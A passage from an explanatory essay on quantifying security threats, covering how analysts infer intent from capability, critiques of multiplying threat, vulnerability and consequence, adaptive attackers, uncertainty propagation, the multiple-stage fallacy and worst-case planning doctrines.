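The dilemma gets worse when leaders don't understand it. Leaders who know that their own weapons are defensive may assume that everyone else knows it too. If another state arms in response, they conclude that it must be planning an attack, since they think it has nothing to fear from them. In a 1949 Senate hearing on the NATO treaty, Senator Tom Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which worries only burglars. Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed, and said that any nation claiming the treaty was directed against it should remember the Biblical saying that the guilty flee when no one pursues them. By that reasoning, a Soviet objection to the treaty was evidence of aggressive Soviet intent.

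A state's weapons are evidence of its intent, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often peaceful states arm too. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a neighbour is aggressive, then sees it expand its army. An aggressive state would do this with probability 0.9. If a peaceful but frightened state would do it with probability 0.6, the chance that the neighbour is aggressive rises to 27 per cent. If the analyst forgets that peaceful states can be frightened and puts their probability of arming at 0.1, the analyst's estimate rises to 69 per cent.

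Jervis also warns of the opposite error, which is to treat an aggressor as an insecure state that can be reassured. The British made this error in the 1930s, when they were inclined to believe that Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of their views on how the First World War had started.

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), by the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, examines what governments use as evidence of an adversary's intent. It draws on interviews and more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, and covers three cases: American views of the Soviet Union under President Carter and in President Reagan's second term, and British views of Nazi Germany before the Second World War. In all three, intelligence organisations inferred the adversary's intentions mainly from its military capabilities, while political leaders relied more on its behaviour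 and their own impressions of its leaders.

Under Carter, American intelligence agencies disagreed about whether the Soviet Union was expansionist or merely opportunistic. But they all treated its military strength as the most important indicator, and those that thought it stronger also expected it to be more aggressive. By contrast, Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, sent the president a table in February 1978 that sorted Soviet conduct into benign, neutral and malignant and did not mention military capabilities.

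Yarhi-Milo partly attributes this to bureaucracy. Intelligence organisations spend most of their resources tracking weapons, which they can count, so they rely on what they know best when judging intentions, which are harder to assess.

If analysts infer intent from capability, multiplying the two adds little. Suppose they always set intent at half of capability. The product is then half the square of capability, so it ranks adversaries as capability alone would, but makes one with twice the capability appear to be four times the threat.

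Errors compound in the same way. If analysts overestimate an arsenal by 20 per cent, and raise their estimate of intent by 20 per cent because of it, they overestimate the threat by 44 per cent. Yarhi-Milo notes that American agencies overestimated Soviet strategic forces and defence spending in the 1980s, and considers this an important reason they overstated Soviet hostility. The agencies did not revise their view of Soviet aims until mid-1989, about a year after Reagan and Secretary of State George Shultz changed theirs.

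The reasoning could also be circular. Analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate Soviet capabilities, then inferred Soviet intentions from those estimates. They did not always notice they were doing so, and could mistake an assumption of hostility for a finding.

Britain's Chiefs of Staff, who headed the armed services, inferred from Germany's military weakness that it would hold back from war. In April 1938 they estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. That November the British military attaché in Berlin also reasoned from military readiness, but he predicted war in the autumn of 1939 and was almost exactly right. The British case is weaker evidence about intelligence organisations, because judging political intentions was mainly the Foreign Office's job.

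The leaders' methods did not guarantee accuracy either. Neville Chamberlain met Hitler in September 1938 and thought Hitler was a man who would keep his word. Yarhi-Milo's three cases do show that the two numbers in the formula may come from a single body of evidence, though all three concern democracies watching dictatorships, and Yarhi-Milo did not set out to judge whether anyone's assessment was correct. An analyst who gives both numbers should say which evidence supports each, and what the intent score would be if the adversary's arsenal were half the size.

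### Adversaries who react

An analyst with separate evidence for capability and intent must still account for adversaries who respond to defences. In *On the Complex Quantification of Risk*, Haimes (2011) treats the mutual dependence of a specific threat and the state of the system it targets as a premise of measuring terrorism risk.

Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, lists several fundamental limitations of the homeland security formula. The formula does not adjust for correlations among its factors, the risks it produces cannot simply be added up, and its scores do not show how to allocate defensive resources. Estimating the probability of an intelligent opponent's actions directly, instead of modelling how the opponent pursues its goals, can also give mistaken results.

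A correlation between capability and intent can reverse the formula's rankings. Suppose an embassy brings in extra guards in tense years, which make up half of all years. In those years the chance of an attack is 0.09, but an attack succeeds only 10 per cent of the time. In quiet years the chance of an attack is 0.01, and an attack succeeds 90 per cent of the time. A nearby museum has a 0.04 chance of an attack every year, and an attack there succeeds 40 per cent of the time. Multiplying the averages gives 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 for the embassy and 0.016 for the museum. But the embassy's chance of a successful attack is 0.009 in either kind of year, so the museum is in more danger.

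An example with two power lines illustrates the other two limitations. Suppose either line can supply a town on its own, a blackout would cost $100 million, and there is a 10 per cent chance that a group destroys both lines on the same night. The expected loss is $10 million. Losing one line alone would cost almost nothing, so an analyst who scores each line separately and adds the results gets a total near zero. An analyst who instead assigns the full cost of a blackout to each line gets $20 million.

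Scoring the lines separately is no better for deciding what to spend. Fully protecting either line would prevent the blackout, so protecting both adds nothing. But the two lines have identical scores, so an agency that works down a list of scores will protect both or neither.

### When the estimate changes the attack

Gerald Brown, an operations researcher at the US Naval Postgraduate School, joined Cox in arguing that terrorism also breaks a deeper assumption of probabilistic risk assessment. Engineers developed this method to estimate the probabilities and consequences of failures in systems such as nuclear reactors. Unlike a reactor, a terrorist might read the risk assessment and act on it.

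Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine experts who rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who learns the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they may be too unlikely to work. The attacker therefore chooses the middle one, and this response to the ranking makes it wrong. Another attacker might have no idea what will work and try whatever the experts rate most likely to succeed. Any ranking then proves correct, even a randomly generated one.

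Keeping the ranking secret would prevent both, but the attacker's choices still affect the factors. Suppose an attack's chance of success varies from day to day, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. An attacker who strikes as soon as the chance is at least 0.5 waits two days on average and succeeds 75 per cent of the time. One who waits for at least 0.9 takes ten days on average and succeeds 95 per cent of the time. The defences are the same in both cases, so to work out "the probability that an attack succeeds, given that it occurs", an analyst also needs to know how patient the attacker is.

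### Two attacks and one budget

In Brown and Cox's main example, the attacker never sees the defender's analysis. The attacker can carry out one of two plans and cares only about succeeding. Both sides know that plan A has a 0.3 chance of success and plan B a 0.6 chance. A successful attack would kill a million people if the defender did nothing. The defender can spend the whole budget against one plan, which would cut the deaths from that plan to 100,000, or split it between the two, which would cut the deaths from either to 200,000.

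A conventional analysis predicts that the attacker will choose B, the better bet. Defending against B then saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 expected lives. Splitting the budget saves 0.6 × 800,000 = 480,000, so the defender should concentrate on B.

Now suppose the attacker can first find out whether B would work. There is a 0.6 chance that it would, and then the attacker carries out B and succeeds. There is a 0.4 chance that it wouldn't, and then the attacker switches to A, which succeeds 30 per cent of the time. Concentrating on B still saves 540,000 expected lives, but does nothing when the attacker switches. Splitting the budget saves

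0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

so splitting is now better by 36,000 lives. The defender's knowledge of the two plans has not changed. Only the attacker's ability to learn more has.

The attacker's research matters only if it can change the attacker's decision. If the research could only show that B's chance is 0.4 or 0.8 and A's is 0.25 or 0.35, B would remain the better choice whatever the attacker found, and the conventional advice would be right.

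If the attacker can research both plans fully and prefers A when both would work, the probability of attack is 0.3 for A and 0.42 for B. Depending on what research is possible, the threat from plan A is therefore 0, 0.3 or 0.4, and the threat from plan B is 1, 0.42 or 0.6. The table shows the expected deaths that remain under each defence, calculated from Brown and Cox's figures.

| What the attacker can research | Defend against A | Defend against B | Split the budget |
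|---|---|---|---|
| Neither plan | 600,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Plan B only | 612,000 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Both plans | 450,000 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

A defender who does not know which row applies can choose the defence with the smallest worst case. Brown and Cox recommend this approach, called robust optimisation, and here it means splitting the budget. The split results in 60,000 extra expected deaths if the attacker cannot research either plan.

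Brown and Cox also conclude that better information for attackers may reduce the threat, but their own figures don't support this. If the attacker can research both plans, there is a 28 per cent chance that neither would work and no attack takes place. They call this the case with the lowest risk for the defender. But every attack in this case succeeds, so the probability of a successful attack is 0.72, against 0.6 when the attacker can research nothing, and there are more deaths despite fewer attempts.

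They suggest, more plausibly, that a defender can discourage attacks by showing that it has looked for weaknesses and closed them. An attacker who expects research to turn up nothing useful has less reason to prepare an attack.

### Ezell's defence

Brown and Cox were answering a 2010 article, *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, in which Barry Ezell and colleagues defended the method. Ezell's group took it for granted that all probabilities depend on what the analyst currently knows, and saw no fundamental difference in this respect between terrorism and natural or engineered hazards. In a reply to the criticism, Ezell said that intelligence analysts obviously consider what terrorists know when estimating the probability of an attack. He also complained that Brown and Cox had offered toy examples without proof that their methods would work on real problems.

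Ezell's approach can handle the two-attack example. An analyst who knows the attacker can research plan B can put the probability of attack at 0.6 for B and 0.4 for A, and the probability of success given attack at 1 for B and 0.3 for A. Multiplying these by the deaths under each defence gives exactly Brown and Cox's answer. The multiplication was sound, but the conventional analysis went wrong because it used the wrong probabilities.

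The analyst doesn't have to know whether the research is possible. If the attacker can research B with probability q and otherwise can research nothing, splitting the budget saves an expected 480,000 + 96,000q lives. Concentrating on B saves an expected 540,000 whatever q is, so splitting is better if q is above 0.625.

Brown and Cox replied that analysts cannot take into account what they do not know. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), they point to another invented example from their first article, in which the defender has records of past attacks but does not know that some attackers were elite and others ordinary.

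| Successful attacks | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

The defender sees only the bottom row, concludes that type A attacks are about four times as likely to succeed as type B attacks, and strengthens the defences against them. But for both kinds of attacker, type B is nearly twice as likely to succeed. Type A looks easier only because most elite attackers have chosen it. If every attacker switched to type B and the success rates in the table held, the share of attacks that succeed would rise from 29 to 49 per cent, while the defender would expect it to fall to 11 per cent.

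Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, and it occurs here because capability and the choice of target depend on each other. The example assumes that elite attackers would still succeed 91 per cent of the time if they used type B routinely. They may have tried it only 11 times because they waited for unusually good openings. If so, even the attackers' own records might be a poor guide to what would happen after a switch.

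Brown and Cox are right that one counterexample, even a toy one, can disprove a general claim. But a counterexample doesn't show how often the formula misleads in practice, and neither side measured that.

Brown and Cox also doubted that experts can supply useful probabilities. Ezell had cited a US military project to forecast international crises, whose standards were 80 per cent accuracy and 70 per cent precision. They quoted an evaluation of the project, which found that naive models could come close to those standards largely by assuming that existing conditions would continue. Such models miss the start and end of every conflict, which is what a government most wants to know about.

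The disagreement is about how an analyst should handle q. Ezell asks experts for a number. When there is no good basis for a single number, Brown and Cox would instead choose a defence that holds up across the possibilities. Both approaches can use conditional probabilities correctly. A sensible test is whether the decision changes over the plausible range of q. If experts' answers run from 0.7 to 0.9, the defender should split the budget whatever the exact figure. If they run from 0.1 to 0.9, their average is a weak reason to concentrate on B.

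Despite the criticism, the literature on terrorism risk still centres on threat, vulnerability and consequence, according to *Danger Zone*, the Combating Terrorism Center's review of more than 60 articles and reports. However, it describes risk as a function of the three factors rather than their product, the looser wording that the National Research Council preferred.

### Modelling the attacker's best response

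Cox proposes working out the attacker's choice instead of guessing it. In a two-level model, the defender considers each possible defence, predicts the attacker's best response to it, and chooses the defence that leads to the least bad outcome.

In this version of Brown and Cox's two-plan example, the attacker can see the defences, does no research and wants to kill as many people as possible. If the defender concentrates on B, plan B would kill 0.6 × 100,000 = 60,000 people on average, but plan A would kill 0.3 × 1,000,000 = 300,000, so the attacker chooses A. The table gives the result for each defence, both for this attacker and for one who cares only about success and therefore always chooses B.

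| Defence | Expected deaths, attacker wants most deaths | Expected deaths, attacker wants success |
|---|---|---|
| Defend against A | 600,000 (chooses B) | 600,000 (chooses B) |
| Defend against B | 300,000 (chooses A) | 60,000 (chooses B) |
| Split the budget | 120,000 (chooses B) | 120,000 (chooses B) |

Unlike fixed probabilities, the model accounts for how the attacker responds to the defense. An analyst who assumed that the attacker would choose B regardless would expect 60,000 deaths after defending against B. If the attacker wants to kill as many people as possible, the true figure is five times that.

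But the best defence depends on the attacker's goal, so a defender using the model still has to judge intent, in the sense of what the attacker wants instead of how likely an attack is. This may be easier, since groups often announce their aims but seldom their plans. Even so, the defender could be wrong about the goal, or the attacker might want something that neither column describes, such as to hit a famous target.

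The model also needs a complete list of attacks. Before September 2001, a defender who left hijacked planes off the list would have calculated the best response to an incomplete list. The model assumes that the attacker sees the defences and calculates correctly, but a real attacker may misjudge them or stick to a familiar method. It also assumes that an attack will happen. To predict whether one will, the defender has to add the option of doing nothing and estimate how attractive the attacker finds it.

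The number of possible defences is also a practical problem. If the defender can either protect or leave alone each of 20 sites, there are more than a million options, and the attacker has a best response to each. Computers can often search these options efficiently, but someone still has to estimate the attacker's chance of success and the damage at every site.

A defender can deal with some of this by running the model for several goals. In the table, splitting the budget leads to 120,000 expected deaths whichever goal the attacker has. Defending only against B leads to 60,000 if the attacker does not care how many people die, and 300,000 if the attacker has the other goal. If the two goals seem equally likely, splitting the budget leads to 60,000 fewer expected deaths. Defending only against B is better if the defender is more than 75 per cent sure that the attacker does not care how many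 people die.

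## Multiplying best guesses and carrying uncertainty through

In Brown and Cox's example, both sides know that plan B has exactly a 0.6 chance of success. In practice, analysts usually have only a range for each factor, and many pick one number from each range before multiplying, so their answer depends heavily on which numbers they pick.

When uncertain factors are independent, the average of their product equals the product of their averages, because their covariance is zero. For example, a die averages 3.5, and the product of two dice averages 3.5 × 3.5 = 12.25. It is a mistake to multiply medians, most likely values or cautious upper values and treat the result as the average.

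### Attacks per year and deaths per attack

Suppose an analyst is unsure how often a group attacks in the long run and how many people its attacks kill on average. The analyst's median for attacks per year is 0.1, with a 90 per cent range of 0.01 to 1, which leaves a 5 per cent chance on either side. The median for deaths per attack is 10, with a 90 per cent range of 1 to 100. The analyst treats the two quantities as independent and gives each a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. This distribution suits quantities that cannot be negative and that experts know only to within some multiple, here about ten times higher or lower.

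The spread of a lognormal factor is σ, the standard deviation of its natural logarithm. The top of a 90 per cent range lies 1.645 standard deviations above the middle, so for both factors

σ = ln(10) / 1.645 ≈ 1.40, and σ² ≈ 1.96

The mean is higher than the median, because the high values are much further from it than the low ones:

mean = median × exp(σ²/2)

Suppose attacks per year and deaths per attack are independent and lognormal, with medians of 0.1 and 10, and that the logarithm of each has a variance of 1.96. Their means are then about 0.27 attacks a year and 27 deaths per attack. Multiplying the two factors multiplies their medians and adds the variances of their logarithms, so the product has a median of 0.1 × 10 = 1 death a year and a σ² of 1.96 + 1.96 = 3.92. Its mean is exp(3.92/2), or about 7.1, which is also the product of the two means. Its 90 per cent range is about 0.04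 to 26.

| Numbers multiplied | Attacks per year | Deaths per attack | Product | Chance that the true figure is higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely values | 0.014 | 1.4 | 0.02 | 98% |
| Medians | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 50% |
| Means | 0.27 | 27 | 7.1 | 16% |
| Upper ends of the ranges | 1 | 100 | 100 | 1% |

All four rows describe the same beliefs, yet the highest product is about 5,000 times the lowest. The expected number of deaths is 7.1, seven times the product of the medians. Most of that difference comes from unlikely but very bad cases, because the worst 5 per cent of the possibilities account for 63 per cent of the mean.

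Multiplying the upper values, as in the bottom row, gives the true upper end of the range only if the factors always rise and fall together. Here, each factor has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding its upper value, but the product has only a 1 per cent chance of exceeding 100. With four such factors, the chance of exceeding the product of their upper values would fall to about 1 in 2,000. An agency that is equally cautious about every factor therefore becomes more cautious overall each time it adds one, probably without meaning to.

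### Simulation

These formulas work only for lognormal factors. For other shapes, analysts use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each factor from its distribution, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. The average of the results estimates the mean, and sorting the results gives estimates of the median and the range. The method also works for factors such as probabilities, which can't exceed 1, and for dependent factors if the computer draws their values together.

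The number of draws matters when rare values dominate the mean. In the lognormal example, a simulated mean would typically be off by about 22 per cent after 1,000 draws and 2 per cent after 100,000.

People who estimate AI risk have adopted this approach. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes asking experts for three numbers per factor, fitting a distribution to those numbers and running a simulation. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does this for the number of attackers, the frequency of their attacks, the chance of success and the harm.

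A range can describe natural variation, the analyst's ignorance, or both. The National Research Council separates the two in its account of flood risk. A river's flow varies from year to year, and engineers are also unsure how often it reaches a given level because their records are short. The council considers it good practice either to state the frequency with bounds that reflect the engineers' ignorance or to combine both kinds of uncertainty in one distribution. In the lognormal example, the range of 0.04 to 26 covers only the analyst's ignorance of the long-run average. The number of deaths would also vary from year to year, with none in most years.

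### The Fermi paradox

Even the correct mean can badly mislead someone who wants to know whether a thing exists at all. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) gives an example from astronomy. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked why, with so many stars in the galaxy, we see no sign of other civilisations. Astronomers often use the Drake equation to estimate how many civilisations there should be. It multiplies seven factors, from the rate at which stars form to how long a civilisation stays detectable, and astronomers nearly always use a single number for each.

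Sandberg and colleagues give a simplified example in which nine factors multiply to give the chance that intelligent life arises at a star, and each factor is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. Setting every factor to its midpoint, 0.1, gives a chance of one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have 100 with intelligent life on average, and the probability that it has none is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But when they drew the factors at random, the galaxy had no intelligent life 21 per cent of the time.

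The average number of civilisations is 100 in both calculations, because each factor has a mean of 0.1. But in the simulation that average depends on a minority of draws with hundreds or thousands of civilisations, and the median is only about 9. The uncertainty has this effect because the same nine unknown values apply to every star. If each star had its own nine values, high and low values would balance out across the galaxy, and an empty galaxy would be as improbable as in the first calculation.

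Sandberg and colleagues then ran the full Drake equation with ranges meant to reflect current science. The mean was 27 million civilisations, the median was 0.32, and there was a 52 per cent chance that we are alone in the galaxy. Much of this comes from the rate at which life begins. They gave that rate a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, which a critic could reasonably call too wide. When they instead drew each factor at random from values that other scientists had published, there was still a 30 per cent chance that we are alone.

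The same thing can happen with a weapon that no terrorist group has yet built. An analyst might take the number of extremist groups in the world, then multiply it by the fraction with enough money, the fraction of those with a trained chemist, and so on. If nobody knows whether one of the later steps is nearly impossible, the expected number of capable groups could be well above one even though there is a good chance that none exist.

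### RAND's simulated cities

RAND used simulation to test ways of dividing homeland security grants. It argued that analysts' best estimates are often likely to be wrong, and that a government should hedge, as an investor who doubted a stock-market forecast would. It therefore looked for the estimate that would do least badly across many possible distributions of risk.

RAND started with a model from Risk Management Solutions (RMS), a company that helps insurers assess catastrophes. Under the model's three outlooks on terrorism, New York's expected deaths were 221, 304 and 401 a year. RAND combined the outlooks into one "aggregated" estimate of each city's share of the national risk, chosen to keep underestimates small whichever outlook was right. RAND compared this estimate with shares based on population, on population weighted by density, and on random numbers.

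Nobody can observe the true risk, so RAND generated 5,000 possible versions of it. For each version, it multiplied every city's RMS figure by a separate random factor between a tenth and ten, then calculated each city's share of the total risk. New York's share ranged from 2.8 to 96.1 per cent, and Baton Rouge's from 0.0002 to 0.27 per cent. Because these ranges do not overlap, an official could be confident that New York faced more risk than Baton Rouge, but not that New York deserved half the money.

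The aggregated estimate had the smallest errors on average and in the worst case. Density-weighted population came fairly close, while plain population did poorly. The order was the same when RAND let the true risk differ from the model by up to a factor of 100.

This test favoured the aggregated estimate, because RAND had built that estimate from the same RMS figures it used to generate the true risks. RAND recognised the problem and ran a second test in which the true risks varied around density-weighted population. Density-weighted population then did best when the factor was five or less. With larger factors, it and the aggregated estimate did about equally well on average, but density-weighted population did better in the worst case. The poor result for plain population is therefore more convincing than the good result for the aggregated estimate.

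The results also depend heavily on how well each method estimates New York's share of the risk, because RAND squared each underestimate. Giving New York 50 percentage points too little counts 100 times as much as giving 25 small cities one point too little each, though it misplaces only twice as much money. The aggregated estimate gave New York 67 per cent of the risk. If the government had divided its $675 million in proportion to these estimates, 32 of the 47 urban areas would have received less than $70,000 combined. RAND did not recommend this, and warned that other ways of counting errors might give different results.

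### Long chains

Some people distrust multiplying many probabilities together because it can make almost anything look improbable. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump, the eventual Republican presidential nominee, a 2 per cent chance of winning the nomination. HotAir's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015) quotes his reasoning that Trump had a 50 per cent chance of surviving each of six stages of the contest, which gives 0.5⁶, or about 1.6 per cent.

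One surprise doesn't prove that the forecast was bad, but the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky criticised its method in *the multiple stage fallacy*. He describes the error as listing many stages, giving each a probability and multiplying them to get a small number. The main fault is not assuming, when estimating each probability, that all the earlier stages have happened. By March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance that he would pass the other two, but prediction markets gave 74 per cent.

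The same fault could affect an estimate of a chemical attack. Suppose a group has to get through six stages, from recruiting a chemist to releasing the gas. There is a one in five chance that the group is competent, in which case it passes each stage with probability 0.9. Otherwise it passes each with probability 0.4. Before the group starts, its chance of passing any particular stage is 0.5, and multiplying six of these gives 1.6 per cent. The true chance is

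0.2 × 0.9⁶ + 0.8 × 0.4⁶ ≈ 0.11

or seven times as much. A group that has passed five stages is probably competent, so its chance of passing the sixth is 0.87. An analyst who used the correct conditional probabilities, which rise from 0.5 to 0.87, would get 11 per cent by multiplying. The fault is in the estimates, and the multiplication is sound.

Yudkowsky names two other faults. Analysts may forget that there is more than one route, such as buying the gas instead of making it, and they tend to avoid probabilities near 1. If each of ten stages has a 95 per cent chance of success, the whole chain has about a 60 per cent chance. An analyst who modestly puts each stage at 85 per cent gets about 20 per cent for the chain. Critics have raised similar worries about Joe Carlsmith's estimate of AI risk, which also multiplies a chain of conditional probabilities.

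Yudkowsky's worst example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics, the freezing of dead people for later revival, would work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that his probabilities were already conditional and that there was only one likely route. But he conceded that it is very hard to imagine having already been surprised several times, and called this a reason to take such predictions less seriously. He still thought the method was probably a good one in general, because businesses successfully use it to predict how many people will complete a series of steps, such as those leading to a purchase. Businesses can count how many of the people who reached each step went on to the next, though, while someone estimating a new kind of attack has to imagine the later steps.

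Experiments don't settle whether breaking a question into parts helps. Without such a breakdown, people often overestimate the chance that several things will all happen, as Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013) note in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*. In *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, business students answered 32 general knowledge questions more accurately when they gave conditional probabilities for someone else to combine. But those questions weren't forecasts, and *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* judges the evidence for multiplying probabilities in yes-or-no forecasts to be quite weak.

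Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024) studied a closer parallel to threat assessment in *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*. They asked 96 people to predict the decisions of others, such as whether Theresa May, then the British prime minister, would call an election within 30 days. Participants first gave a direct probability. They then estimated the chance that the move would succeed and the lowest chance of success at which the person would try it. A participant who thinks the first chance is higher than the second should consider an attempt more likely than not. Nearly 64 per cent of participants contradicted themselves at least once, either by giving a direct probability below 50 per cent when the first chance was higher or by giving one above 50 per cent when it was lower. Many of them had a chance to revise their direct forecast but left the contradiction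 in place. An analyst who has both a direct estimate and a product should therefore compare them, and re-examine both if they differ widely.

### When a decision needs the range

Suppose a security programme would halve the deaths in the lognormal example, and the government values each life saved at $10 million. Based on the mean, the programme would save about 3.5 lives a year, worth $35 million, but based on the median it would save only half a life, worth $5 million. At a cost of $20 million a year, the programme would be worth buying only if the government used the mean.

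The mean is the right single figure here, because the benefit is proportional to the number of deaths. But the programme is worth its cost only if there would be more than four deaths a year without it, and the chance of that is 24 per cent. The government should therefore consider finding out more before it commits. Knowing the true figure in advance would be worth about $12 million a year on average, mainly because the government could usually skip the programme.

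If the programme cost only $200,000 a year, it would be worthwhile at anything above 0.04 deaths. Nearly the whole range is above that threshold, so officials could safely work with a single figure.

The range also matters when harm is not proportional to the quantity being estimated. A hospital that can treat 30 casualties at once will cope with an attack that injures 20 people, but many patients may die waiting after one that injures 200. To decide how many beds to keep, the hospital needs to know the range of possible casualties as well as the average.

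### What simulation cannot repair

A simulation uses the ranges the analyst enters, and experts' ranges are often too narrow. If the two 90 per cent ranges in the lognormal example should have been 80 per cent ranges, the expected number of deaths rises from 7 a year to 25. The medians don't change, so an analyst who looked only at them would miss the increase.

A simulation also omits any scenario the analyst did not include, however many draws it runs. The RMS model covered 37 kinds of attack, including anthrax and hijacked aircraft, but RAND noted that it omitted suicide bombers and attacks on tankers of liquefied natural gas. The National Research Council doubted that longer lists would solve the problem, because experts have little basis for judging attacks that nobody has seen, and too many speculative scenarios make the results less useful. An analyst can add a term for "everything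 else", but its probability is hard to estimate. In the first version of Kaufman's cryonics estimate, the various "other" categories alone gave a 75 per cent chance of failure.

The reasoning behind the calculation may also be wrong. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) consider a report that puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. They suppose that the report's argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed and that, if it is, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possible flaw.

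A one in a thousand chance of a flaw may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite studies of hospitals, where staff got the dose wrong in roughly 1 to 2 per cent of cases even though lives depended on it. The model or the theory behind it can also be wrong, as when an analyst assumes that terrorists will not react to new defences. Refining the simulation does not correct these errors, but a second estimate from an independent argument can help. If each argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are is one in a million.

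## Assuming the worst about intent

Intent is usually harder to put a range on than capability, and many planners do not try. They set it at its maximum, as if the adversary were certain to attack whenever it could. If intent runs from 0 to 1, the formula becomes

threat = capability × 1 = capability

Actors A and B, which both scored 0.09, score 0.9 and 0.3 when we assume the worst about their intent. The assumption multiplies A's score by ten and B's by only about three, because A's intent was less hostile. It therefore exaggerates the threat most for the least hostile actors.

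### The case for it

Intent can change faster than a government can build up its forces, so planners have to decide what to buy before they know who the enemy will be. Leaders can also hide a plan more easily than an army. In *Recalibrating U.S. Intelligence Strategy for an Uncertain Global Order*, Bick and Potter (2026) recall that days before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, Vladimir Putin told the German chancellor he would pull them back.

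Commanders who rely on a belief about intent can also lose battles. When President Truman and General MacArthur met on Wake Island on 15 October 1950, during the Korean War, both thought China was unlikely to intervene. Chinese troops appeared in Korea about eleven days later. American and allied forces kept advancing towards the Chinese border without preparing any defence, whereas a general who assumed maximum intent would have stopped and dug in. On 26 November the Chinese attacked in force. In *Anticipating Surprise*, Grabo (2002) blames the near disaster on neglect of what the Chinese army could do.

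Some mistakes about intent also cannot be undone, and precautions cost little by comparison. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million a year and would prevent a loss of $1 billion if an attack came. It is worth buying if the chance of an attack is above one in a thousand a year. Officials who disagree about whether the chance is 1 per cent or 50 per cent can assume 100 per cent and still make the right decision. The assumption does no harm when even the lowest plausible estimate of intent would justify the same spending, and it avoids an argument they may be unable to settle.

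### The capabilities doctrine

After the First World War, the US Army taught its intelligence officers to estimate what an enemy could do instead of what it intended to do. *Notes on Some Aspects of Intelligence Estimates*, a 1950s CIA journal article by Harold Kehm, explains why. Under the previous doctrine, officers worked out the enemy's mission and used it to deduce the enemy's next move. Critics thought this required too much clairvoyance and tempted officers to guess the worst the enemy could do, then stake everything on that guess. One instructor argued for the new doctrine by citing a German commander who had changed his mind four times in one day and issued three different orders.

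The capabilities doctrine tells the commander to test each possible plan against every enemy capability, which is easy to confuse with assuming the worst. Kehm criticises an officer who instead taught his staff to choose the plan with the best chance against the enemy's "most dangerous capability". Choosing a plan this way means assuming that the enemy will use that capability, so it is a guess about intent and a return to the older doctrine.

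Suppose an enemy can attack a town with tanks over a bridge or with infantry through a wood. If the defenders put every gun at the bridge, they will lose 100 men if the tanks come and 600 if the infantry do. If they divide the guns, they will lose 200 men to the tanks or 150 to the infantry. An officer who thinks only about the tanks will put every gun at the bridge, but dividing the guns loses fewer men on average unless the chance of a tank attack is above 82 per cent.

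As the example shows, the choice can still depend on how likely each attack is. The doctrine called for intelligence officers to report the relative probability of each capability where they had evidence, though Kehm says people too often forgot this part.

Kehm found two other faults in how officers applied the doctrine. They listed remote possibilities as capabilities, and lazy officers stopped after a single forecast even though capabilities change. By June 1944 the Germans could do far less against the Normandy landings than anyone could have predicted the previous September. Kehm wanted every estimate to include a short paragraph on intentions that either gave the evidence for them or stated that there was no reliable evidence.

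### Planning for an unnamed enemy

The Department of Defense's *Quadrennial Defense Review Report* (2001) applied similar thinking to all American defence planning. It replaced a "threat-based" model with a "capabilities-based" one. The old model, as GAO describes it, focused on specific adversaries and places, for example by planning for two major wars at once. The new one focused more on how an adversary might fight than on who it would be or where the war would happen. The department reasoned that nobody could know which state or group would threaten the United States decades later, but planners could anticipate the weapons and methods it might use. The department had largely finished the review before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and published it on 30 September.

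This is a reasonable way to plan for an unknown future, but it still requires judgements about intent. No budget can cover every weapon that someone might acquire. The review accepts that resources are finite, and asks for forces that can carry out each mission "at an acceptable level of risk". To decide what is acceptable, officials need some idea of how likely each kind of attack is. The review also expects adversaries to rely on surprise and deception, which is a judgement about what they would choose to do.

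### Strong friends and frightened rivals

If every state's intent is set to 1, friends and enemies differ only in capability, and Britain's larger nuclear arsenal makes it a greater threat to the United States than North Korea. No American official believes this. Planners tend to leave friends off their list of threats and assume the worst about everyone else. They are still judging intent, but only as a yes or no, and they don't have to justify the judgment.

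*The Danger of False Peril* (Stigler, 2016) warns American officers against threat inflation, which means treating a threat as greater than it is. The article is deliberately biased against alarm because Stigler thinks most writing on national security is biased toward it.

Stigler's main example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President Kennedy put the chance of war at "between one in three and even", and some people estimated that a nuclear war could kill more than 200 million. On those figures, the expected loss from the confrontation was at least 67 million lives. Leaving the Soviet missiles in Cuba would have been as dangerous only if it had raised the chance of a similar war later by at least 33 percentage points.

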